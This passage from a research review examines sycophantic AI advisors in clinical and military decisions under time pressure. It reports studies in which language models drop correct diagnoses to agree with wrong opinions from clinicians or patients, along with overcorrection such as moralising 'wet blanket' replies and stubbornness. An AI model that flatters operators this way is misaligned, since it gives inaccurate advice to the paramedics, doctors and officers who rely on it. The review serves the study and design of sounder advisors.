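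Invented sources made a false claim more persuasive to the models when it came with the question, but less persuasive when the user raised it afterwards. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the sources more closely after they had answered.

Ping and colleagues also found that how often models gave in varied more between questions than between models. So a hospital or navy can't rely on a published score and would have to run a flip test on its own kind of cases, with the opinion placed where its operators would normally put it.

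### When a professional holds the wrong view

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested how much the source of a mistaken opinion affects models' diagnoses. They gave seven models the facts of 1,035 medical cases in stages and asked for a diagnosis. They then told each model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. Every model was less accurate when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to clinicians than when it was attributed to neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

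The clinicians' opinion led GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to replace 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, compared with 15 for the neighbours' opinion. In 88% of those 116 cases, it adopted the diagnosis the clinicians suggested. Although it could decline to answer, it did so in only 43 of the cases it had first got right. The two prompts differed in more than the source, so Fang and colleagues ran another test that changed only the description of the source. GPT-5-mini was then right 65% of the time with clinicians as the source and 72% with neighbours, a smaller gap in the same direction.

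Larger commercial chatbots have the same weakness. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave 200 dental and jaw cases to ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, the chatbots were right 58.8% of the time when they saw only the case, and 35.5% when the prompt also included a wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist. Gemini 3 was the most accurate without the specialist's opinion, at 65%, but its accuracy halved when the opinion was included. DeepSeek's fell by only 15.5 points. Someone choosing an advisor by its ordinary test score would have picked one of the easiest to mislead. The researchers had switched off the chatbots' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have changed the results in either direction.

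The chatbots also rated their own confidence, which fell from an average of 90% to 77% when a specialist disagreed. They were then no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Pilots in the icing simulator stalled less often when they could see how confident their advisor was. An advisor that had taken the operator's opinion into account could not give them that benefit, so its confidence figure would have to come from an assessment made without the opinion.

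Some deference to specialists is reasonable, because they are usually right. The specialist in these tests was always wrong, so the tests measured the harm from deference but not the benefit. Still, a second opinion should add something to the operator's own. If the advisor has already given weight to the paramedic's view, and the paramedic then takes the advisor's agreement as support, the paramedic is counting the same view twice.

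Patients can sway models too. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a simulated patient who pressed a wrong belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the belief in 23.2% of conversations overall and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, adopting plausible alternatives in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. Sonnet 5 never accepted made-up diseases, whereas Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, accepted them half the time.

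Counting only the cases where a model adopts the user's belief understates the problem. When the patient expressed mild doubt and named no diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong, so some of these changes did no harm. But a paramedic who asks "Are you sure?" to test an advisor may get a different answer, and that change is little evidence of whether the first answer was sound.

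Medical training seems to help models stand up to patients. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations about plausible alternatives, compared with 79% for the original. However, Fang and colleagues found that clinicians could mislead medical models especially easily. MedGemma-27B changed 320 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after hearing from clinicians, but only about a dozen after hearing from neighbours. Medical training may therefore teach a model to resist patients but defer to doctors, which would be worrying in an advisor for doctors or paramedics. This is a guess, because Fang and colleagues did not compare medical models with the same models before medical training.

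### What an advisor's agreement is worth

Like disagreement, an advisor's agreement is informative only if it depends on whether the operator is right. In terms of odds,

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreeing if right ÷ chance of agreeing if wrong)

Suppose a paramedic has even odds of being right about a difficult case. An independent advisor agrees 90% of the time when the paramedic is right and 10% of the time when the paramedic is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 9, so the paramedic should be 90% sure. A sycophantic advisor agrees 95% of the time when the paramedic is right and 60% of the time when the paramedic is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so the paramedic should be about 61% sure.

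The table shows what would happen over 200 such patients, with the paramedic right about 100 and wrong about the other 100.

| Advisor | Agrees when the paramedic is right | Agrees when the paramedic is wrong | Chance of being right after agreement | Chance of being right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Sycophantic | 95 | 60 | 61% | 11% |

When either advisor objects, the paramedic is probably wrong, and the two advisors' objections are almost equally reliable. But the sycophantic advisor objects to only 40 of the 100 errors and endorses the other 60, while the independent advisor objects to 90.

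A paramedic who sees only the word "agree" cannot tell whether it came from an independent or a sycophantic advisor. If the advisor is sycophantic, a paramedic who assumes it is independent will feel 90% sure and be wrong 39% of the time. One who considers both kinds equally likely should be about 73% sure, which is still 12 points too high.

Knowing about sycophancy is only a partial defence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This user can still become dangerously confident in a false belief, even if the chatbot never states a falsehood. Real users may do worse. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

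In the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them and almost never changed their answer, although its agreement was scripted and so gave no evidence that they were right. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to give their final answer after agreement, compared with 6.0 seconds after contradiction. These averages include moments when people at home were distracted, and the researchers' statistical model gives estimates of 2.6 and 4.7 seconds. An advisor's agreement therefore shortens the operator's final review, which is the only remaining check on a mistake they share. The faster decision is not necessarily biased, because there is less to think about when nobody has objected.

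When the advisor contradicted them, participants who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident in it on the seven-point scale, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Whether the voice sounded human or robotic made no measurable difference, so making an advisor sound more like a machine is unlikely to make people more careful. The participants were lay people, mostly under 35, with no real patient and no time limit. Professionals may react less strongly.

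### Keeping the operator's view out of the answer

The most direct remedy is to withhold the operator's view from the model. Telling the model to ignore that view is less effective, since in the trial by Everett and colleagues the model's answers drifted towards the physicians' despite such an instruction.

Operators may find advice less pleasant when it ignores what they believe. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, the people whose chatbot ignored their guess did best, but their confidence fell by an average of 57 points out of 100, while confidence rose by 5 points with the default chatbot. An operator who loses that much confidence might hesitate when they should act, so an advisor that raises doubt also has to offer a way to settle it, such as an ECG.

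Even when an operator's conclusion is hidden from the advisor, the operator's choice of facts can still bias its advice. A paramedic who has settled on panic may type in the fast breathing, the tingling and the bereavement but leave out the jaw ache. The advisor will then conclude that it is probably panic, even if the paramedic never mentions panic. To prevent this, the advisor could take readings directly from the monitor and ask about symptoms from a fixed list. The paramedic could add observations missing from the list, such as "grey skin", without adding a diagnosis.

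Software can also reword the question before the model answers it. For example, it could change "How do I calm her down?" to "What could explain these findings, and which explanation is most urgent to rule out?" The evidence for rewording is indirect. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models diagnosed the same clinical facts less accurately in a patient's own voice than in a clinician's. Having the model rewrite the account in a clinical voice before reasoning about it halved that gap and raised accuracy. Forcing the account into a fixed schema narrowed the gap by as much but lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, so a rigid form can lose important information.

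That experiment changed the voice of the story but did not include a mistaken belief. Rewording could also carry the user's belief into the new prompt, for instance by calling the patient "anxious" instead of "breathing fast". A developer could check for this with a flip test on the rewording step. Two prompts that differ only in the user's opinion should produce the same reworded version.

If the operator's view has to stay in the prompt, adding a rival diagnosis may help. In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right 59% of the time when the prompt gave only the clinicians' wrong diagnosis, and 83% when it also named the right one without saying how many clinicians supported each. But part of this gain probably came from having the right answer in the prompt, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. In an emergency nobody knows which diagnosis to add, so the software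 would have to list several.

Reliable reference material gives a model only limited protection against users' false claims. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions, users still talked the models out of a correct answer 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% when the instructions didn't include it. The drop was larger, from 3.7% to 1.3%, when the false claim came with the question.

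Another option is to add a second model that sees only the data. The first model can talk with the operator, while the second produces an assessment that the conversation cannot influence. None of these studies tested such a pair, but Shapira and colleagues offer some relevant evidence. When a user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's answer more often than the user's, and results from a lookup tool were especially influential. A conversational model might therefore give proper weight to the second model's assessment if it arrived as a tool result, though it would presumably give the same weight to a mistaken assessment.

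Ordinary software could compare the second model's assessment with the operator's entry and show any conflict directly. This would be safer than letting the conversational model decide whether to mention it. The second model should also differ from the first in more than its instructions, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Training and overcorrection

Developers have made progress on sycophancy through training. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies (too discouraging, dismissive or moralising). A gloomy tone differs from a factual objection, but either can make an operator stop listening.

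A more serious form of overcorrection is stubbornness. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that conflicted with their own, when half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's resistance to suggestions made it harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Sonnet 5's 98% is not ideal either, since half of the suggestions were wrong, but it did respond more to a trustworthy source than to a bare opinion.

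Instructions to avoid sycophancy had the same side effect. When Shapira and colleagues added prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user, the models deferred less but also became less responsive to reliable sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models).

The researchers then looked for a cause inside two small open-weight models. They identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, the numbers that determine its output, as important for sycophancy and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights it selected were the same. Sycophancy and the ability to learn from a correction therefore seem to depend on some of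 the same weights, but not all, so training might be able to reduce one and keep the other.

An advisor can also overcorrect by objecting too readily to operators who are right. Suppose training changes the sycophantic advisor in the paramedic example so that it agrees 70% of the time when the paramedic is right and 10% of the time when the paramedic is wrong. It catches 90 of the 100 errors, and its agreement is almost as informative as the independent advisor's. But it also raises 30 false challenges for every 100 correct diagnoses, three times as many as the independent advisor. The paramedic is right in one in four of the cases where it objects.

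A flip test with only wrong opinions would miss both kinds of overcorrection, because an advisor that never changed its answer would pass. Testers also need cases where the operator is right and cases where new evidence should change the advisor's answer. For example, if an advisor suspects a heart attack, testers could tell it that the paramedic thinks it is panic, and check that its assessment stays the same. They could then add a normal ECG and check that the advisor lowers its estimated probability of a heart attack, but not to zero, since the first ECG does not always show one.

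## When is a challenge worth the time it takes?

Every challenge takes time, and most challenges go to operators who were already right. A challenge is worth making if the operator is reasonably likely to be wrong, the challenge is likely to correct the mistake, and the mistake would do much more harm than the delay. By this standard, an advisor should seldom challenge experienced operators, and when it does, the challenge should be early and brief. Another reason to challenge early is that, in experiments on time pressure, hurried people tend to keep the first answer they encounter.

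### What extra time buys

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) had 47 people predict whether students would pass or fail a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. Each person had 10 seconds for some students and 15, 20 or 25 seconds for others. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI prediction. They chose cases where participants, who had practised on 15 other students, should have been able to spot the mistake.

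Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore helped people when they knew something that counted against the prediction, but did not make them more contrary in general.

A second experiment, with 479 people, aimed to give extra time where it would help most. One group had 25 seconds per student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% for a group that had about 18 seconds for every student. Another group had the same 25 and 10 seconds but could also see whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and was right 43.8% of the time in these cases. The extra time seems to have helped only people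 who knew why they had it, although a warning about low confidence might have helped as much without the extra time.

Even the best of these groups did much worse on those cases than people working without the AI, who were right 61.8% of the time. More time and a warning only partly offset the harm from seeing a wrong answer. Across all the students, accuracy was about the same in every group.

A challenge that only makes the operator pause, such as "Are you sure?", may delay the decision without improving it. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes gained at least a minute when he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark, but nobody used that time to give him the aircraft's correct altitude.

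### Hurry favours whatever came first

Researchers often measure the influence of advice by the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between a person's first answer and the advice that the person then moves:

w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Here, *I* is the initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI's figure of 40% and settles on 30%, the pathologist has moved halfway towards the AI's figure, so *w* is 0.5.

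Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this idea to the pathology experiment with the ten-second countdown. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, and it gives values below 0 or above 1 when people move away from the advice or overshoot it. The researchers therefore used a version that stays between 0 and 1, and left out cases in which all three figures were the same:

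R = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The 28 experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Neither figure is alarming, since moving about halfway towards independent advice is generally reasonable, according to an analysis the researchers cite, though people usually move only about 30%.

The second formula also doesn't distinguish movement toward the advice from movement away from it. If a pathologist goes from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40%, w is −0.5, but R is 0.25, which wrongly implies that the AI was slightly persuasive. The experts made their second estimates at least two weeks after their first, so some of the change was probably ordinary inconsistency, which a countdown may increase. The true rise in reliance could therefore be smaller than the measured rise.

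Relying on the AI also had benefits. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice was less helpful near the 25% threshold that decides whether a sample is suitable for a genetic test. When experts followed the AI and moved their estimates across that threshold, they moved 29 to the correct side and 38 to the wrong side.

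In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) varied both the time pressure and when the advice appeared. Participants used sets of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and an inferior or wrong one the rest of the time. Each of the 316 participants in the main experiment worked either with or without a countdown.

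| When the advice appeared | Countdown | Matched the AI's poor advice | Time per puzzle | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 41% | 76 seconds | 0.77 |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 59% | 41 seconds | 0.74 |
| After the person's own answer | No | 36% | 79 seconds | 0.79 |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 44% | 55 seconds | 0.76 |

Under the countdown, answering before seeing the advice protected people from poor advice but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and scores were similar. At these average speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes when shown the advice first and about 22 when answering first. Multiplying by the average scores gives about 22 points for advice first and 17 for answering first. If the puzzles were patients in a queue, the added waiting would do more harm than the avoided mistakes would have done.

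Time pressure does not always make people follow an AI more. Shaw and Nave gave 485 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a version of ChatGPT secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one. People who consulted it without a time limit followed 80% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed 67% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones. Time pressure may have removed their slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the change in pattern could be chance, and some people may have run out of time before entering a right answer.

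Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving people less time for their first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

Most of these findings make sense if hurried people keep the first answer they saw or formed. They accept advice more often when it appears with the problem, and they have less time to change their minds if they have already answered. The pathologists fit the first case, because their own estimates were two weeks old and the AI's figure was the first one they saw that day. This explanation fits less well with Swaroop and colleagues' finding that participants who answered first matched poor advice slightly more often under the countdown, though that increase was uncertain.

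Research without AI has found similar effects, though not consistently. Rosbach and colleagues' paper on false confirmation cites a study by Ask and Granhag in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed, and a study of software testers in which time pressure made no significant difference.

An advisor can challenge a working assessment only after the operator has formed one, so time pressure probably works against the challenge. The time the operator has left to reconsider therefore matters more than the time the advisor needs to write its message.

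### The quick test

Officers in a fight cannot spend long deciding whether to think further, so the STEP training by Cohen and colleagues included the quick test. Officers think further only if delay is tolerable, an error would be serious, and the situation is unusual or doubtful. Otherwise they should probably act at once.

Experienced officers gain time by estimating the real deadline more accurately. Less experienced officers usually take the range of the enemy's weapons from the manual, and once their ship is inside it, they stop thinking and are ready to shoot. More experienced officers ask at what range this enemy has fired in the past, whether the night is dark, and what the pilot would have to do before firing, such as change altitude or send a message. They also choose tripwires, events that would make them respond immediately, and prepare the response while they continue to think.

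Suppose the manual gives a range of 30 miles, but this enemy has never fired from more than 20. An aircraft approaching at six miles a minute takes 100 seconds to cover the difference. If the ship needs 40 seconds to get ready to fire, a captain who prepares during those 100 seconds can wait until the aircraft reaches 20 miles to decide whether to fire. A captain who hasn't prepared must decide 40 seconds earlier.

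Predicting when an enemy will fire from past behavior is risky because one who has always fired from 20 miles may fire from 25 this time. Preparing to fire also carries a risk, since a crew that is ready may find it easier to fire. Preparation should therefore consist of steps that the crew can reverse and that the other pilot will not mistake for an attack.

Experience also affects how officers apply the other two conditions. Less experienced officers think mainly of their ship's survival and of destroying the enemy, while more experienced ones give more weight to the risk of an international incident or even to their own careers. Both groups notice when an aircraft does not behave like a routine patrol, but more experienced officers are quicker to notice that it does not behave quite like an attacker either.

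Cohen and colleagues based this account on interviews about nine incidents. Their two trials could not show whether officers learned to judge the available time, because the researchers paused the scenarios while the officers answered questions.

For the paramedic with the panicking patient, the quick test supports doing an ECG. The patient is awake and talking, a missed heart attack could kill her, and jaw ache is unusual in panic. The paramedic's partner can fetch the stretcher while the ECG records, so it may add almost no delay.

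The quick test leaves out two possibilities that an advisor has to allow for. Further thought may not help. In one of the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who received a list of points to check were no more accurate than those who did not. Further thought might also lead an officer to abandon a correct assessment.

### A rule for the advisor

The advisor should challenge when the expected benefit of correcting a mistake exceeds the cost of delay plus the expected harm of a false challenge:

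p × r × L > D + (1 − p) × f × H

- p is the chance that the operator is wrong
- r is the chance that the challenge corrects an operator who is wrong
- L is the cost that the correction avoids
- D is the cost of the delay
- f is the chance that the challenge makes an operator who is right change to a wrong answer
- H is the harm that this change causes

The first two conditions of the quick test correspond to D and L. The third is a rough way to judge p, because operators are more likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

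The value of p should reflect what the advisor knows at that moment. Suppose that 5% of an operator's assessments are wrong, and that the advisor challenges 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 assessments:

| | Challenged | Not challenged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Operator right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 challenges, or about 30%, are justified. The advisor catches four in five errors, but an operator would find more than two-thirds of its challenges mistaken. For half of its challenges to be justified, it could challenge no more than about 4% of correct assessments.

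A challenge can be worth making even when there is only a 30% chance that the advisor is right and the operator is wrong. Suppose challenges correct half of the operators who are wrong and mislead 5% of those who are right, and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the harm of one mistake counts as 1, the expected benefit is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the expected harm is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. The challenge is worth making unless the delay does more than 11.5% as much harm as a mistake.

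The message is useful when the data conflict with the assessment, but if the advisor sent it in every case, p would be only 5%. The expected benefit would fall to 0.025 and the expected harm would rise to 0.0475, so the message would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

### When operators are usually right

A second example compares an advisor that always challenges with one that always echoes the operator. Suppose challenging preserves 90% of right assessments and corrects 60% of wrong ones, while echoing preserves 98.75% and corrects 10%. If q is the share of assessments that are right at the start, the share that are right at the end is

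challenging: 0.90q + 0.60(1 − q)

echoing: 0.9875q + 0.10(1 − q)

Challenging operators and echoing them produce the same share of right decisions when operators start out right about 85% of the time. If they start out right 70% of the time, challenging produces 81% right decisions and echoing 72%. If they start out right 95% of the time, challenging produces 88.5% and echoing about 94%, so constant challenges make good operators worse.

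The skin-lesion data from Wies and colleagues suggest that the line can be much lower. Given how often their physicians kept or changed their answers, it would lie between 53% and 54%, well below the 66% they got right on their own.

An advisor that challenges selectively can still help very good operators. In the first example, operators are right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in the cases the advisor challenges, which is well below the 85% line. At the second example's correction rates, operators would decide about 110 of those 135 cases correctly if the advisor challenged their expectations and 98 if it echoed them.

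The 85% line also assumes that the two kinds of mistake cost the same. If leaving an error uncorrected costs L and overturning a right assessment costs H, challenging is better when

q < 0.5L ÷ (0.5L + 0.0875H)

| Relative costs | Challenge if operators start out right less than |
|---|---|
| An uncorrected error costs ten times as much | 98% of the time |
| Both cost the same | 85% of the time |
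| Overturning a right assessment costs ten times as much | 36% of the time |

The delay caused by a challenge lowers the line. If both mistakes are equally harmful and each delay is a tenth as harmful, the line falls from 85% to 68%.

The harm a challenge can cause or prevent depends on which assessment the advisor is questioning. If a paramedic believes that a patient is having a panic attack, an unnecessary ECG does much less harm than a missed heart attack. If the paramedic suspects a heart attack, an advisor that suggests panic could delay treatment, so it would need much stronger evidence. Aboard a warship, missing a real threat and firing on a false one can both be disastrous, as the Stark and the Vincennes showed. Comparing the harms therefore offers less guidance, and more depends on correctly estimating the probability that the operator is wrong.

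### When operators stop listening

The rule treats each challenge separately, but operators remember the earlier ones. Clinicians who receive many unhelpful warnings begin to dismiss even the useful ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of such warnings and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Overriding a warning is not necessarily a mistake, since many are irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses nine out of ten warnings is unlikely to read the remaining ones carefully.

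*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder in the same visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways.

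The problem with the reminders seems to have been that clinicians received too many at once, and too many that contained nothing new. Clinicians did not gradually lose interest in newly introduced reminders, which they would have been expected to do if they were simply getting used to them. If that is right, an advisor can reduce the problem by raising only its most important objection, and by repeating it only when new evidence appears.

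In the example with 135 challenges, suppose fatigue halves the correction rate from 60% to 30%. The advisor would then correct 12 errors instead of 24 but interrupt just as often. Tired operators would probably ignore more of the false challenges too, which would prevent some harm. An operator who ignored every challenge would lose only the time spent dismissing them, but would gain nothing from the advisor. A false challenge therefore does harm that the rule leaves out, because it makes the next justified challenge less likely to work.

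Medical alerts are an imperfect guide to other emergencies. A doctor may see dozens of warnings in a day, whereas a naval AI advisor might object to an identification once a month. A captain would be less likely to tire of such rare objections, but would also have little experience judging when to believe them.

### Cheap and costly challenges

More false challenges from an advisor are acceptable if each one takes very little time. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, "Jaw ache and sweating not explained by panic, ECG now" takes about two and a half seconds to read. The average AI reply in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was 294 words, which would take more than 70 seconds to read, long enough for an aircraft at the speed of Flight 655 to cover almost eight miles.

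| Challenge | Time it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trend arrow changes to "climbing" | A glance | The operator may not look at it |
| One line names a check, such as an ECG | A few seconds to read, plus the check | The check may not settle the question |
| The operator must answer before seeing the advice | About 14 extra seconds per puzzle in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues | It slows down every decision, including the right ones |
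| A paragraph argues for another assessment | More than a minute for 294 words | It can persuade people even when it is wrong |

Because the arrow interrupts nobody, it can stay on the screen all the time, but it may also fail to correct a mistake. The air-threat officer aboard the Vincennes, for example, overlooked the altitude on his own console. A line that names one check is harder to miss.

A challenge that names a familiar check may also be easier to act on under stress. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, they still carried out well-rehearsed steps from a checklist, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. A paramedic under stress may therefore be more reliable at recording an ECG than at following an argument about why the diagnosis could be wrong.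 Hou and colleagues also cite research in which emergency workers often disregarded tools they found cumbersome or slow.

No experiment has compared these four kinds of challenge under time pressure, but a study by Swaroop and colleagues suggests when a slower format is worth using. They divided participants into those who often matched the AI's poor advice and those who seldom did. On hard puzzles under the countdown, the first group scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The second group did about as well either way and was faster when the advice came with the puzzle. People's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted fairly well which group they would fall into later, so software could learn whom to slow down. But this analysis was exploratory, and it concerned people who trusted the AI too much, whereas an advisor that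 counters expectations must handle people who trust their own assessment too much.

The format also depends on how much time remains. When the false military code appeared aboard the Vincennes, the crew would have had time to read one line about where the reply came from and to query the aircraft again. Once crew members began reporting that the aircraft was descending, they would have had time to read little more than the word "climbing" beside its track.

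## How can such an advisor be built and tested?

A developer could use existing parts to build an advisor that counters operators' expectations. One program would assess the sensor data without access to the crew's labels, a second would compare that assessment with the labels, and a display would show a single line of text. Testing the advisor is harder, because researchers have to give experienced operators a wrong expectation and record who corrects it in time. The American armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

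### Who uses such systems now

The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps American staffs find and choose targets. The head of the Pentagon's AI office told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had over 50,000 users and, with a related data platform, had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He says its engineers built tools that "amplify human judgment". His statement covers how fast the system works, but not whether its users judge targets more accurately.

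Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approves a strike.

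Critics argue that giving a person the final decision means little if they have no time to examine the evidence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. That pace makes hasty approval plausible, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

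Reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, conflict in a similar way. Just Security relays reporting that operators often treated its recommendations as if they came from a person. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

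All of these accounts concern strikes on targets that staff had selected. They offer little evidence about how AI affects decisions in air defence, such as when an aircraft approaches a ship, because the operator may have less time and the other side may fire first.

AI is still uncommon in ambulances. Hou and colleagues list language models that draw on medical literature, programs that help dispatchers, and software that interprets heart tracings, but describe their use in emergency work as limited. The clinicians they interviewed worried about reliability, legal liability and losing professional autonomy. The trials that measured how an advisor responds to a doctor's existing diagnosis took place at a desk, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen at the roadside.

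### What the rules require of the human check

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It covers only weapon systems, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it leaves out software that recommends targets but does not fire. They list sycophancy among the ways such software could fail, for example by understating likely civilian deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They base this on experiments with language models, not on a known military incident.

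The policy may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. It is unclear whether a new version has appeared. A House committee wants the policy to cover AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection and a store of reports on failures and near misses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, thought the draft's path through Congress was uncertain.

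A separate bill from July would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. It exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The exemption is understandable, since it may be impossible to consult a second source in seconds, but it means the requirement would not apply in a setting where operators have very little time to question a machine.

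Campaigners want stricter limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objects that the directive never defines human judgement and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Research on time pressure makes their worry reasonable, but nobody has measured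 how often this loss of control happens in real operations.

China's military newspaper, PLA Daily, addressed sycophancy more directly in an article of 9 June that called it a "severe threat", as summarised by Liu (2026) in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The article argued that a model could distort its assessments and ignore alternatives, and so confirm a choice commanders had already made. This agrees with laboratory findings on language models, but the article is a warning and reports no tests on Chinese officers.

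The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from US regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. A paramedic with a minute to act could review "Jaw ache and sweating not explained by panic", but hardly a page of reasoning.

### What an experiment with cadets measured

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could switch. On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education.

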